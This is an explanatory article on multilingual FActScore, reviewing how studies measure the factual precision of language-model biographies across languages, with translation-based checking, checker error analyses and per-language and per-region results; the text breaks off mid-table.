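# Multilingual FActScore: measuring the factual precision of biographies that language models write in languages other than English

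## How FActScore works and how it is applied to other languages

FActScore measures the factual precision of texts written by language models. It splits a text, usually a biography, into single statements, compares each one with a reference text such as Wikipedia, and gives the percentage that the reference text supports. It does not penalize omissions, so a biography of three correct sentences can score 100%. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *FActScore* and built every part of it for English.

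Three groups applied FActScore to other languages in 2024. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had models write biographies of national leaders in nine languages and translated the non-English ones into English before checking them. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Kim and colleagues (2024) evaluated each component of the procedure separately against annotations by native speakers. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) covered 19 languages and varied the language of both the prompt and the reference text.

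### From a biography to a score

The procedure starts by prompting the subject model, the model under test, with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. If the model declines to answer, that person is left out of the calculation. Otherwise, a second language model splits each sentence of the biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each state one piece of information. In an example from Min and colleagues, a single sentence naming three of Ylona Garcia's television programmes yields eight atomic facts, including that she appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show. The method scores atomic facts rather than whole sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

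A retriever then searches the person's English Wikipedia article for the five passages that best match the atomic fact. The checker, again a language model, receives those passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", and its answer becomes the label. Write $A_y$ for the set of atomic facts in a biography $y$, and $C$ for the reference text. The score of one biography is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

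where the bracketed term is 1 if $C$ supports the fact $a$ and 0 if it does not. The FActScore of a model $M$ is the average of this over all prompts $x$ that the model answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the reference text supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the reference text does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies with these assumptions in mind, because facts such as birth dates and terms of office leave little room for opinion, and Wikipedia covers people fairly well and fairly consistently. Biographies also let them vary the subjects' nationality, profession and fame. Biographies suited the multilingual studies too, because Wikipedia has articles on the same well-known people in many languages.

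The fit is still imperfect. Two annotators labelling the same biography agreed on about nine facts in ten, and most of their disagreements were over facts whose support really was debatable. Weighting every fact equally is even harder to defend. Shafayat and colleagues point out that "attended MIT" and "attended a renowned university" each count as one fact, although the first is far more informative.

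### The English results

The scores that made FActScore known are now out of date. Min and colleagues chose 183 people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, across four world regions and five levels of fame. They paid freelancers to check by hand the facts in the generated biographies against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the related model InstructGPT scored 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

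The 58.3% is slightly harsher than it appears because it counts irrelevant facts the same way as unsupported ones. "Irrelevant" was the annotators' third label, used mostly for facts that elaborate on an earlier unsupported fact. For example, if Garcia never appeared in a programme, whether it was a TV show is irrelevant. Of ChatGPT's total, 50.0% was supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the remaining 14.2% represents prompts it declined. Dividing the 50.0 by the 85.8 that it did answer gives 58.3%. Without the irrelevant facts, the score would be 64.5%.

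Hand-labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure. They reported an error of under 2%, which is the gap between the automatic average and the human average for one subject model, using whichever checker came closest for that model. One of their two recommended checkers combined a small Llama model with a statistical test of how well a fact's wording fits the Wikipedia passages. Its average differed from the human average by 0.4 points for ChatGPT's biographies and by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI's. The other checker was ChatGPT itself, which was off by 6.8 points for its own biographies and by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI's.

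A small gap in the average is also weak evidence that the individual labels are right. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT was better than the Llama combination at spotting unsupported facts, with an F1 score of 80 against 70. (F1 combines how many of the unsupported facts a checker catches with how often the facts it flags are actually unsupported.) But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were unsupported facts labelled "supported", which raised the average. The Llama combination made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out, which may not happen in Bengali or Swahili.

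Across a dozen subject models, the two checkers' scores had a correlation of 0.99, so they rank the models almost identically. But correlation doesn't measure differences in level, and in the results that Min (2023) released with the official code, GPT-4 scores 73.1% with one checker and 59.9% with the other. The same caution applies to *OpenFActScore* (2025), which rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and matched the original results with a correlation of 0.99. It makes the measure cheaper and easier to reproduce, but it doesn't establish which percentage is right. The level matters a good deal in comparisons between languages, because a checker that is more lenient in one language than in another will produce a gap in scores even when the biographies are equally accurate.

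Companies still use the FActScore prompts but have changed most of the rest of the test. In the version described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 lists the claims in each biography and then looks them up on the open web. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking on these prompts was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it, according to OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Models have plainly improved since 2023, but subtracting 3.7 from the old ChatGPT's 41.7% of unsupported facts doesn't show by how much, because the checker, the reference text and the definition of an error are all different.

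### Unsupported facts and short texts

The label "not supported" covers both facts that the reference text contradicts and facts on which it has no evidence, so an unsupported fact may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people and found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books did.

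Three in thirty is a modest share from a small sample, and it comes from English Wikipedia, by far the largest edition that Chataigner and colleagues compare, with 6.8 million articles against 154,000 in Bengali. True facts probably lack support more often when the reference text contains less information. Chataigner and colleagues call the differences they measured "hallucination gaps". Hallucination usually means false content that a model presents as fact, so the name is accurate only to the extent that the unsupported facts are false.

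A model can raise its precision by saying less, which complicates comparisons between languages if it writes shorter biographies in some of them. In a hypothetical example, a model writes about the same politician in English and Bengali. The English text has 20 atomic facts, and the reference text supports 12 of them (60%). The Bengali text has 8, of which 5 are supported (62.5%).

- English: 12 / 20 = 60%
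- Bengali: 5 / 8 = 62.5%

The Bengali text scores higher, although it contains five supported facts and the English text contains twelve. It also has only three unsupported statements, while the English text has eight. The score measures precision, which is only part of what makes a biography useful. Real models show the same effect. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision in 2023, but GPT-4 wrote about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of declined prompts next to the score.

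The official code also contains an optional length penalty. It multiplies the score of a biography with $n$ atomic facts by

$$p = \exp\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{n}\right) \text{ if } n \le \gamma, \qquad p = 1 \text{ if } n > \gamma$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is 10 by default, which Min equates with roughly two sentences, and setting it to 0 turns the penalty off. In the invented case, the Bengali text has $p = \exp(1 - 10/8) = \exp(-0.25) \approx 0.779$, so its score drops from 62.5% to 48.7%. The English text has more than ten facts and keeps its 60%, so it now scores higher than the Bengali text. The penalty affects only very short texts. If the Bengali biography had contained eleven facts, seven of them supported, it would have kept its full 63.6% and still scored higher than the English one.

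Chataigner and colleagues use the same threshold but print the penalty as $\exp((1-\gamma)/n)$, which is most likely a misprint. The two versions agree only for a text with a single fact. With eight facts, the printed version gives 0.325, which would lower the Bengali text's score to about 20%. It also creates an odd jump, because a text with ten facts would lose more than half its score while one with eleven would lose nothing. Shafayat and colleagues define their score without a penalty, which is another reason not to compare percentages from the two studies.

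### Resource levels and the three set-ups

Studies of this kind sort languages by resource level, meaning how much text is available for training models. They usually estimate this from a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chataigner and colleagues based their grouping on *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), which divided 37 languages into high, medium, low and extremely low resource levels. In Chataigner and colleagues' list, English has by far the largest share, at 46% of the archive. Japanese, French, Spanish, Chinese and Polish count as high-resource, with shares between 1.8% and 5.1%. The medium group ranges from Vietnamese and Turkish (0.99% each) to Hindi (0.18%). The languages below that group are, in descending order, Bengali (0.10%), Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese (0.002%).

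A language's number of speakers poorly predicts its share of the archive. Bengali has about 273 million speakers and Hungarian 17 million, but Hungarian's share is more than five times Bengali's.

The shares change slowly. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) puts English at 43% and Hindi at 0.20% in early 2025. The boundaries between the classes are much less settled. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) classes languages with shares between 0.01% and 1% as medium-resource, which would move Bengali, Malay and Tamil up a class. A claim that precision falls in "low-resource languages" therefore depends partly on where its author set the boundary, so figures for single languages are safer to compare.

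When the subject model writes in a language such as Korean, a researcher must choose the language of the prompt, the language in which to check the facts, and the reference text. The later studies use three combinations of these choices. Chataigner and colleagues' notation for them gives the language of the prompt first and the language of the Wikipedia edition second.

| Prompt | Checking | Reference text | Notation |
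|---|---|---|---|
| In the language | In English, after translation | English Wikipedia | (lang, en) |
| In the language | In the language | Wikipedia in that language | (lang, lang) |
| In English, asking for an answer in the language | In English, after translation | English Wikipedia | (en, en) |

Translate-then-check, the approach of Shafayat and colleagues, translates the biography into English and runs the English procedure on it. In-language checking extracts and checks the facts in the language of the biography. A third variant differs from translate-then-check only in that the request to the subject model is in English, such as "Tell me a biography of [person] in French".

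The (lang, en) and (en, en) scores can therefore be compared directly. Both use the same translator, checker and reference text, so a difference between them reflects how the subject model responds to the language of the prompt. A difference between (lang, en) and (lang, lang) is much harder to interpret, because (lang, lang) uses a different reference text, requires the checker to work in a different language, and has no translator. The biographies are the same in both settings, so a lower score in (lang, lang) could come from any of these changes.

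In-language checking also takes more work to set up, since somebody has to replace each English part. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) did this for Spanish and Danish by building a reference collection from the Wikipedia articles in those languages and replacing an English tokenizer, which splits text into units a model can process, with a multilingual one. Both languages have plenty of text online, and checking is harder in languages that have less. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested fact-checking in ten African languages, on claims about health, culture and news, and found that language models could not verify them reliably. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt improved one model by up to 43%, and training on the task raised accuracy by up to 26%, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed. Until someone has done that work for a given language, translating into English first remains easier, though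 it adds any errors the translator makes.

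## Translating the biography into English before checking it

Translate-then-check adds a translator to the English procedure. The score is fair only if the translator preserves the facts and the English procedure is itself accurate. Shafayat and colleagues tested both conditions for Multi-FAct, using text originally in English. Kim and colleagues ran a harder test on biographies that models wrote in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali.

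### The Multi-FAct procedure

Multi-FAct covers English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. GPT-4 translated the prompt, "Write a biography of" followed by a name, into the eight other languages, and native speakers verified the translations. To get each name in the right script, Shafayat and colleagues took the local spellings from links between Wikipedia editions or had GPT-4 produce them. Native speakers checked a sample of the names and found almost all of them correct.

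The subject model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments) then wrote the biography, and GPT-3.5 translated it into English. Mistral-7B, a small open model, split the translation into atomic facts and checked them against passages from English Wikipedia.

A second checker, called a nonparametric model, judged the same facts. An ordinary language model predicts a missing word from what it absorbed in training, whereas a nonparametric one predicts it from the wording of a text supplied to it, here the Wikipedia article. It hides the tokens of the fact (words or pieces of words) one at a time, and estimates how probable each hidden token is. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of a fact $a$, it accepts the fact when their average probability exceeds a threshold:

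$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid a \text{ without } t_i,\ C) > 0.3$$

Min and colleagues used the same 0.3 threshold for English. Multi-FAct counts a fact as supported only if both Mistral and the nonparametric model accept it. The nonparametric model can catch errors that the language model misses. In an example from Min and colleagues, their language-model checker accepted the false statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, even with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The nonparametric model rejected it because a passage called him a Canadian architect.

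Shafayat and colleagues had two main reasons for checking in English. Wikipedia editions differ in size and scope, so using a separate reference text for each language would make the scores hard to compare. The retriever and the nonparametric model also worked best in English, and the nonparametric model had no counterpart in the other languages. When they skipped translation in a trial with French and Korean, native speakers found the Korean atomic facts reasonably good, but without a nonparametric model the scores didn't match those of the full pipeline. Cost was also a factor, because models break Korean text into more tokens than English text, and in early 2024 the team knew of no small open model that could split text into atomic facts in such a varied set of languages.

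Chataigner and colleagues ran into that last problem when they used Mistral for in-language checking. In most languages, Mistral translated the atomic facts into English while splitting the text, without being asked to. Their in-language scores therefore come partly from comparing English facts with passages in another language.

Splitting facts is less of an obstacle with newer models. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 extract facts in English directly from biographies in French, Chinese and Azerbaijani, which combines translation and splitting in one step. They compared the output with human annotators' lists of facts. Their adaptation of the FActScore extractor reached an F1 of 54.0 on Azerbaijani sentences and 52.9 on English ones, so having to translate did not measurably lower its score. Another extractor,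 Claimify, scored higher in both languages, with 70.5 on Azerbaijani and 75.2 on English. Its lead may be partly due to the annotation method, because the annotators revised automatic drafts that Claimify had probably produced. The biographies were also Wikipedia articles written by people, which may be easier to split than Azerbaijani text written by a model.

### The round-trip test

Before testing translation, Shafayat and colleagues compared their version of the English procedure with human labels. On 44 of ChatGPT's English biographies from the original study, the human scores averaged 62.6% and the automatic scores 64.0%. They define the error as the human score minus the automatic score, so it was −0.014 here. A negative error means that the pipeline was too generous.

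The average human and automatic scores are close, but the human scores vary much more across biographies, with a standard deviation of 0.238 against 0.127 for the automatic scores. This suggests that the pipeline rates poor biographies too high and good ones too low. If so, it would also understate real gaps between languages.

To test the translation step, Shafayat and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the human-annotated English biographies into the eight other languages. They then ran Multi-FAct on the translations as if a model had written them in those languages, so GPT-3.5 translated them back into English before the checking. Translation shouldn't change how much of a text is true, so the final score should match the human score of the English original. They later repeated the test twice, translating back into English with Google Translate in one run and GPT-3.5 in the other.

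| Language | Correlation with human scores | Mean error, GPT-3.5 | Mean error, GPT-3.5 (repeat) | Mean error, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 0.84 | −0.014 | – | – |
| German | 0.83 | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| French | 0.80 | −0.004 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | −0.014 | −0.012 | +0.058 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | −0.015 | −0.016 | +0.017 |
| Arabic | 0.82 | +0.021 | +0.028 | +0.051 |
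| Chinese | 0.81 | +0.040 | +0.029 | +0.088 |
| Korean | 0.80 | +0.009 | +0.006 | +0.045 |
| Bengali | 0.84 | +0.027 | +0.022 | +0.057 |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that translation has little influence on the score. The correlations support this, since even the lowest is only 0.04 below that of untranslated English. The mean errors are also small, but they differ in direction. In the first run, the pipeline scored English 1.4 points too high and Chinese 4.0 points too low, so the same content would score 5.4 points lower in Chinese. In Multi-FAct's actual results, GPT-4 scores about 13 points lower in Chinese than in English, and an effect of this size could account for two fifths of that gap.

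Estimates for single biographies are much less certain. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14 in every language, so an estimate for one text is often off by 13 points. Averaging over many biographies removes most of this variation. If the test used the same 44 biographies, as the identical English error suggests, the uncertainty of each mean is about $0.13/\sqrt{44} \approx 0.02$. Errors like Swahili's −0.015 are then compatible with zero, and the Chinese error is borderline.

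Google Translate did worse, with a mean error of 0.038 across the eight languages against 0.004 for GPT-3.5. The second figure understates GPT-3.5's error a little, because its negative and positive errors cancel. Ignoring the signs, the average error is still clearly lower for GPT-3.5, at 0.017 against 0.041. Shafayat and colleagues had already decided against Google Translate because in preliminary tests it didn't keep a person's gender consistent through a text. Bengali and Swahili pronouns don't mark gender, so a translator has to infer "he" or "she" from the context. A wrong guess can make a true statement look false, which fits with the mostly positive errors but hardly explains the 0.058 for Spanish.

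### Why the average error is close to zero

The near-zero errors also depend on combining two checkers that are each far too generous. Shafayat and colleagues ran the round-trip test with each component separately. Averaged over the eight languages, the errors were:

| Checker | Mean error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without Wikipedia passages | −0.276 |
| GPT-3.5 with passages | −0.175 |
| Mistral with passages | −0.169 |
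| Nonparametric model alone | −0.121 |
| Mistral with passages and nonparametric model | +0.004 |

Suppose the human annotators found support for 63 of 100 facts. With these errors, Mistral would accept about 80 of the 100, the nonparametric model would accept about 75, and both would accept about 62. That last total is almost exactly right because the unsupported facts that both checkers accept offset the supported facts that one of them rejects.

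That balance depends on how accurate the text is. On PerplexityAI's relatively accurate biographies, Min and colleagues found that a Llama checker with passages was off by only 0.1 points and the nonparametric model by 1.4, but combining the two gave a score 9.9 points too low. When the subject model makes few errors, the combined checker has few unsupported facts to wrongly accept, so little offsets the supported facts it wrongly rejects. Multi-FAct's checker would probably be too strict with today's models for the same reason.

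Chataigner and colleagues also tried adding the nonparametric model to a version of Mistral-7B, but dropped it because the error rose from 0.11 to 0.12 on ChatGPT's biographies and from 0.11 to 0.17 on PerplexityAI's. Their result differs from Multi-FAct's, probably because the two groups measured different things. Chataigner and colleagues report much larger errors for Min and colleagues' checkers than Min and colleagues do, perhaps because opposite mistakes didn't cancel out in their measure. If so, adding the nonparametric model corrects the average without improving the individual judgements.

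### Biographies composed in other languages

A more basic limit of the round-trip test is that all of its texts began in English. GPT-4 translated well-formed English sentences into Korean or Bengali, and GPT-3.5 only had to translate them back. A model that writes a biography directly in Bengali may produce awkward or ambiguous sentences, or spell a foreign name in a way the translator doesn't recognize. The test doesn't measure how much meaning translation would preserve in those cases.

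Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same reference article before and after translation. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro wrote biographies directly in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and native speakers labelled the facts. Google Translate then put both the facts and the local-language Wikipedia page into English. Multi-FAct switches to the English Wikipedia article at this point. Because Kim and colleagues did not, a change in accuracy comes from the language and the translation, not from a richer reference text.

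They tested four checkers on Gemini's facts, both in the original language and after translation. The table gives the percentage of facts that each checker labelled the same way as native speakers who could search the whole web.

| Checker | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.9 → 78.2 | 73.4 → 81.6 | 55.6 → 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 79.5 → 82.6 | 65.2 → 79.6 |
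| Gemini Pro | 74.3 → 69.0 | 77.9 → 76.3 | 60.6 → 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.2 → 84.9 | 85.9 → 84.1 | 86.0 → 84.0 |

Translation helped most where the checker was weakest. Mistral gained almost 18 points in Bengali and GPT-3.5 more than 14, while neither gained as much as a point in Spanish. GPT-4 lost one or two points in every language, but on biographies it had written itself, it gained 2.7 points in Spanish and lost 4.5 in Bengali. There was thus little reason to translate for a checker as good as GPT-4, but a strong reason to translate Bengali biographies for Mistral, the checker that Multi-FAct used.

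Part of the gain came from greater leniency. Using only the Bengali Wikipedia page, native speakers found support for 57.5% of Gemini's facts. GPT-3.5 estimated 59.1% before translation and 73.0% after it, so the FActScore itself became less accurate. GPT-3.5's labels still agreed better with the web-based ones after translation because many of the extra facts it accepted were true, even though the page didn't support them. But leniency doesn't explain the whole gain, since Mistral and GPT-3.5 still improved in Arabic and Bengali when Kim and colleagues used labels based on Wikipedia.

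Translation can help both the retriever and the checker, and Kim and colleagues separated the two effects by changing the order of the steps. They used Gemini as the checker and counted a label as correct if it agreed with native speakers who had consulted one Wikipedia page. For Gemini's Bengali biographies, accuracy was 71.9% without translation. It rose to 79.5% when they translated first and then searched in English, but fell to 70.3% when they searched in Bengali and translated only the passages they found. The whole gain therefore depended on searching in English. One multilingual retriever they tested had a recall of 67.7% in English and 51.2% in Bengali, and a checker can't use a passage that the retriever misses to confirm a fact.

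Translating first didn't improve accuracy on GPT-4's Bengali biographies, although it had on the other model's. Accuracy for GPT-4 was 70.6% without translation, 70.1% with translation first and 65.0% with retrieval first. Retrieving first, in Bengali, gave the lowest accuracy for both models. In Spanish and Arabic, the order of the steps changed accuracy by less than two points for either model.

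More recent evidence also favours translation for small checkers. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models evidence along with claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. When GPT-4o-mini translated the claims into English, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.9% to 50.5% for Romanian and from 24.7% to 64.2% for Greek. Qwen 2.5 7B, which was better at both languages before translation, gained only 8.4 and 4.2 points.

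These jumps probably exaggerate the benefit. Nearly all the claims were false, and Shah counted only "Refuted" as correct, so a model could improve by giving that answer more often. Llama still did better on English claims, at 80%, and Shah attributes the remaining gap partly to context lost in translation. But the English claims were different ones and may have been easier to refute.

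## What the studies found by language and by region

In the 2024 studies, scores differ between languages by more than translation errors can explain, but the ranking of the languages depends on which model wrote the biographies, who the biographies are about and which measure is used. The differences between regions are much smaller and could be due to chance.

### Scores by language in Multi-FAct

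Shafayat and colleagues had models write in every language about the same 80 people, the 2015 leaders of 20 countries from each of four continents. They chose the year at random from the period before large language models, so that there would already be some information about each leader on the web. The table gives the FActScores, in per cent, of five of the eight models they tested.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
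|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.3 | 57 | 59 | 70 | 47 |
| German | 62.7 | 57 | 60 | 66 | 43 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 59 | 65 | 62 | 46 |
| English | 61.5 | 57 | 58 | 70 | 44 |
| French | 61.3 | 59 | 58 | 64 | 42 |
| Bengali | 58.2 | 12 | 58 | 36 | 40 |
| Arabic | 51.5 | 24 | 51 | 45 | 32 |
| Korean | 48.7 | 18 | 52 | 45 | 40 |
| Chinese | 48.7 | 40 | 53 | 43 | 40 |

GPT-4's scores don't follow resource level. Swahili makes up 0.008% of Common Crawl and comes third, while Chinese makes up 4.17% and shares last place. The top five languages are within two points of each other, a difference that could be chance with 80 biographies per language. The 13-point gap between English and Chinese is too large to be chance, though translation error may account for part of it.

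In the scores reported by Shafayat and colleagues, English leads in the number of correct facts but not consistently in accuracy, although they conclude that it has a consistent advantage in both. English ranks fourth in accuracy for GPT-4 and is first or joint first only for the three Claude models. GPT-4's Bengali biographies were almost as accurate as its English ones, but they were shorter and contained fewer facts.

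The writing system fits these results better than resource level does. For all eight models, each of the five languages written in the Latin alphabet (Spanish, German, Swahili, English and French) scored at least as high as each of the four written in other scripts. Transliterated names are one possible cause. A model prompted in Korean has to recognize Mahamadou Issoufou, then president of Niger, from a Korean transliteration, and the translator has to restore the usual English spelling afterwards. Shafayat and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and nine languages are too few to settle it.

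The gap also depends heavily on the model. Bengali scored 45 points below English with GPT-3.5 and 34 points below with Claude 3 Opus, but the two languages scored the same with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.0 Pro the gap was only four points, mainly because the English score was low.

### Scores by resource level in 19 languages

Chataigner and colleagues found that FActScore was lower in languages with fewer resources. They tested six open models on 485 people in 19 languages, using two sizes each of Llama-3, Aya-23 and Qwen2. They gave each model three wordings of every request and averaged the scores of the three answers for each person. The table shows the FActScore, in per cent, for each combination of prompt language and Wikipedia edition. The last column gives the number of facts per biography in the (lang, en) set-up.

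| Resource level | (lang, en) | (en, en) | (lang, lang) | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 82 |
| High | 69.3 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 73 |
| Medium | 61.3 | 64.7 | 47.8 | 59 |
| Low | 47.6 | 56.9 | 44.4 | 34 |

When models were prompted in each language and their biographies were checked in English, precision was 24 points lower in the low-resource languages than in English, and the biographies contained less than half as many facts. Multiplying average precision by the average number of facts gives roughly 59 supported facts in an English biography and 16 in one in a low-resource language.

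Asking in English for an answer in the other language narrows the gap to 17 points, so the language of the request seems to cause part of the gap. Small differences between the two set-ups mean little, though, because scores for English biographies differ by 1.9 points on average, and by 4.0 points for the larger Llama model, when the prompts differ at most by the added words "in English". Prompt wording also matters more in low-resource languages, where a person's score had a standard deviation of about 10 points across the three wordings, compared with 5 in English.

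Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers that were in the wrong language or had fewer than 20 distinct words. Between 71% and 95% of answers passed, depending on the model and the prompt language. The models rarely answered in Malay or Javanese, so the low-resource row probably represents mostly Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. An English reply to a Javanese request fails the user but doesn't lower the score. The Llama models initially passed only 22% of the time when the prompt was written in the language being tested, because they tended to reply in English. Adding an instruction such as "in French", written in the prompt's language, raised the pass rate to 88%.

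The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table again uses the (lang, en) set-up.

| Model | FActScore, English | FActScore, low-resource | Facts, English | Facts, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 8B | 70.2 | 28.4 | 75 | 19 |
| Aya-23 35B | 75.1 | 28.3 | 80 | 21 |
| Llama-3 8B | 70.5 | 54.3 | 82 | 43 |
| Llama-3 70B | 66.7 | 67.4 | 92 | 48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73.0 | 37.8 | 83 | 32 |
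| Qwen2 72B | 73.5 | 57.4 | 86 | 29 |

Llama-3 70B was as precise in low-resource languages as in English, although it wrote only about half as many facts. The precision of the two Aya models was more than 40 points lower in low-resource languages than in English. If every model counts equally, leaving out the Aya models reduces the average gap from about 26 points to 17. Aya-23 doesn't officially support any of the low-resource languages in the test, but neither does Llama-3, so official support is a poor guide to precision.

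All 485 people have Wikipedia articles in all 19 languages, including Javanese, whose edition has only 73,000 articles. They are therefore very famous, and a disproportionate number are US citizens. Min and colleagues' English results suggest that less famous people would get much lower scores, but those results don't show whether the gaps between languages would grow or shrink.

The two studies also disagree about particular languages. With English checking, Chinese followed the high-resource pattern in Chataigner and colleagues' results, but GPT-4's Chinese biographies tied for last place in Multi-FAct. The choice of models may explain some of the difference, since the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese. The studies also covered different people and used different prompts and translators. They agree more closely that models write fewer facts in languages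 with little training text.

### Hallucination rates per token

A larger comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), found no link between a language's resource level and accuracy. It covered 30 languages and 11 open models with at most 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote two questions about each of 25,685 articles from the Wikipedia editions in the tested languages. The models wrote long answers, and a detector based on Llama-3 8B compared each answer with the article and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

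Because the detector makes mistakes, ul Islam and colleagues corrected its count:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

Here $H$ is the number of tokens the detector marked and $N$ is the number of tokens in all the answers. $P$ is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and $R$ is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks. For example, if the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with $P = 0.6$ and $R = 0.75$, the estimated rate is 8%.

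Hallucination rates ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. The rates didn't correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models gave longer answers in better-resourced languages, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but not a higher proportion.

This result is compatible with a gap in biographies because the tests differ. The two biography studies asked about the same people in every language, but ul Islam and colleagues used different articles for each language, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones. They also counted tokens instead of facts. A wrong date makes a whole atomic fact false but may affect only a few tokens in a long sentence.

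The correction may also work less well in low-resource languages. Human annotators labelled answers in only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish). For the other 25, $P$ and $R$ came from texts into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. If the detector misses more of the natural errors in Sindhi than of the inserted ones, the Sindhi rate is too low. In defence of the method, ul Islam and colleagues show that rates based on the two kinds of test data have a correlation of 0.83 in the five languages. But all five have plenty of text online, and some correlation is likely anyway because both sets of rates use the same count of marked tokens.

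Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the opposite pattern in a smaller set of languages. They gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. They counted any departure from the passage as a hallucination, whether or not it was true. Their classifier marked tokens from the largest model, a Llama variant with 70 billion parameters, as hallucinated at rates of 2% in English, 5% in German, 7% in Danish and 15% in Icelandic. The rates for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose in the same order, from 3% to 36%.

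Classifier errors may account for some of the Icelandic rate. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages, and their accuracy figures, about 90%, are for Danish and German. They add that models split words from such languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to mark something. Their test also measures how well a model sticks to a text it is given, whereas a biography depends on what the model learned in training.

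### Newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated either biography test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest equivalent is *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model without instruction training. The model wrote biographies of 50 people from the original FActScore data, and 41.3% of its claims were correct in English, compared with 27.5% in Hindi. The biographies averaged 12.7 claims in English and 11.7 in Hindi, so length explains little of the difference.

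GPT-5.6 Luna judged the claims in this test without a reference text. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 109 English claims and 83% of 71 Hindi claims, which the annotators read in translation. Its errors could therefore shift either score by several points.

Srey and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by fine-tuning the model to tell true Hindi statements from false ones as well as it did with the English versions. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, yet precision in the Hindi biographies rose five points, to 32.9%. The model may therefore have already encoded some facts that it didn't use when writing in Hindi, but a rise of this size is weak evidence for that when the test covered only 50 people.

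Leading models still do somewhat worse in low-resource languages on other tasks. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages on questions about a passage. The drop was much larger for open-weight models. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse in other languages than in English, and the gap was generally larger for languages with fewer resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had both the best English score and the largest gap. Both tests supply the relevant text, so they don't show how accurately these models write about people from memory.

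### Scores by region

Multi-FAct also compared leaders from different continents. The table gives GPT-4's average FActScore for each group and the standard deviation (SD) for each language, all in per cent.

| Language | Africa | America | Asia | Europe | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 8.7 |
| German | 62.2 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 9.4 |
| Swahili | 64.3 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 9.6 |
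| English | 60.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 8.6 |
| French | 59.5 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 11.0 |
| Bengali | 57.9 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 14.9 |
| Arabic | 49.3 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 16.7 |
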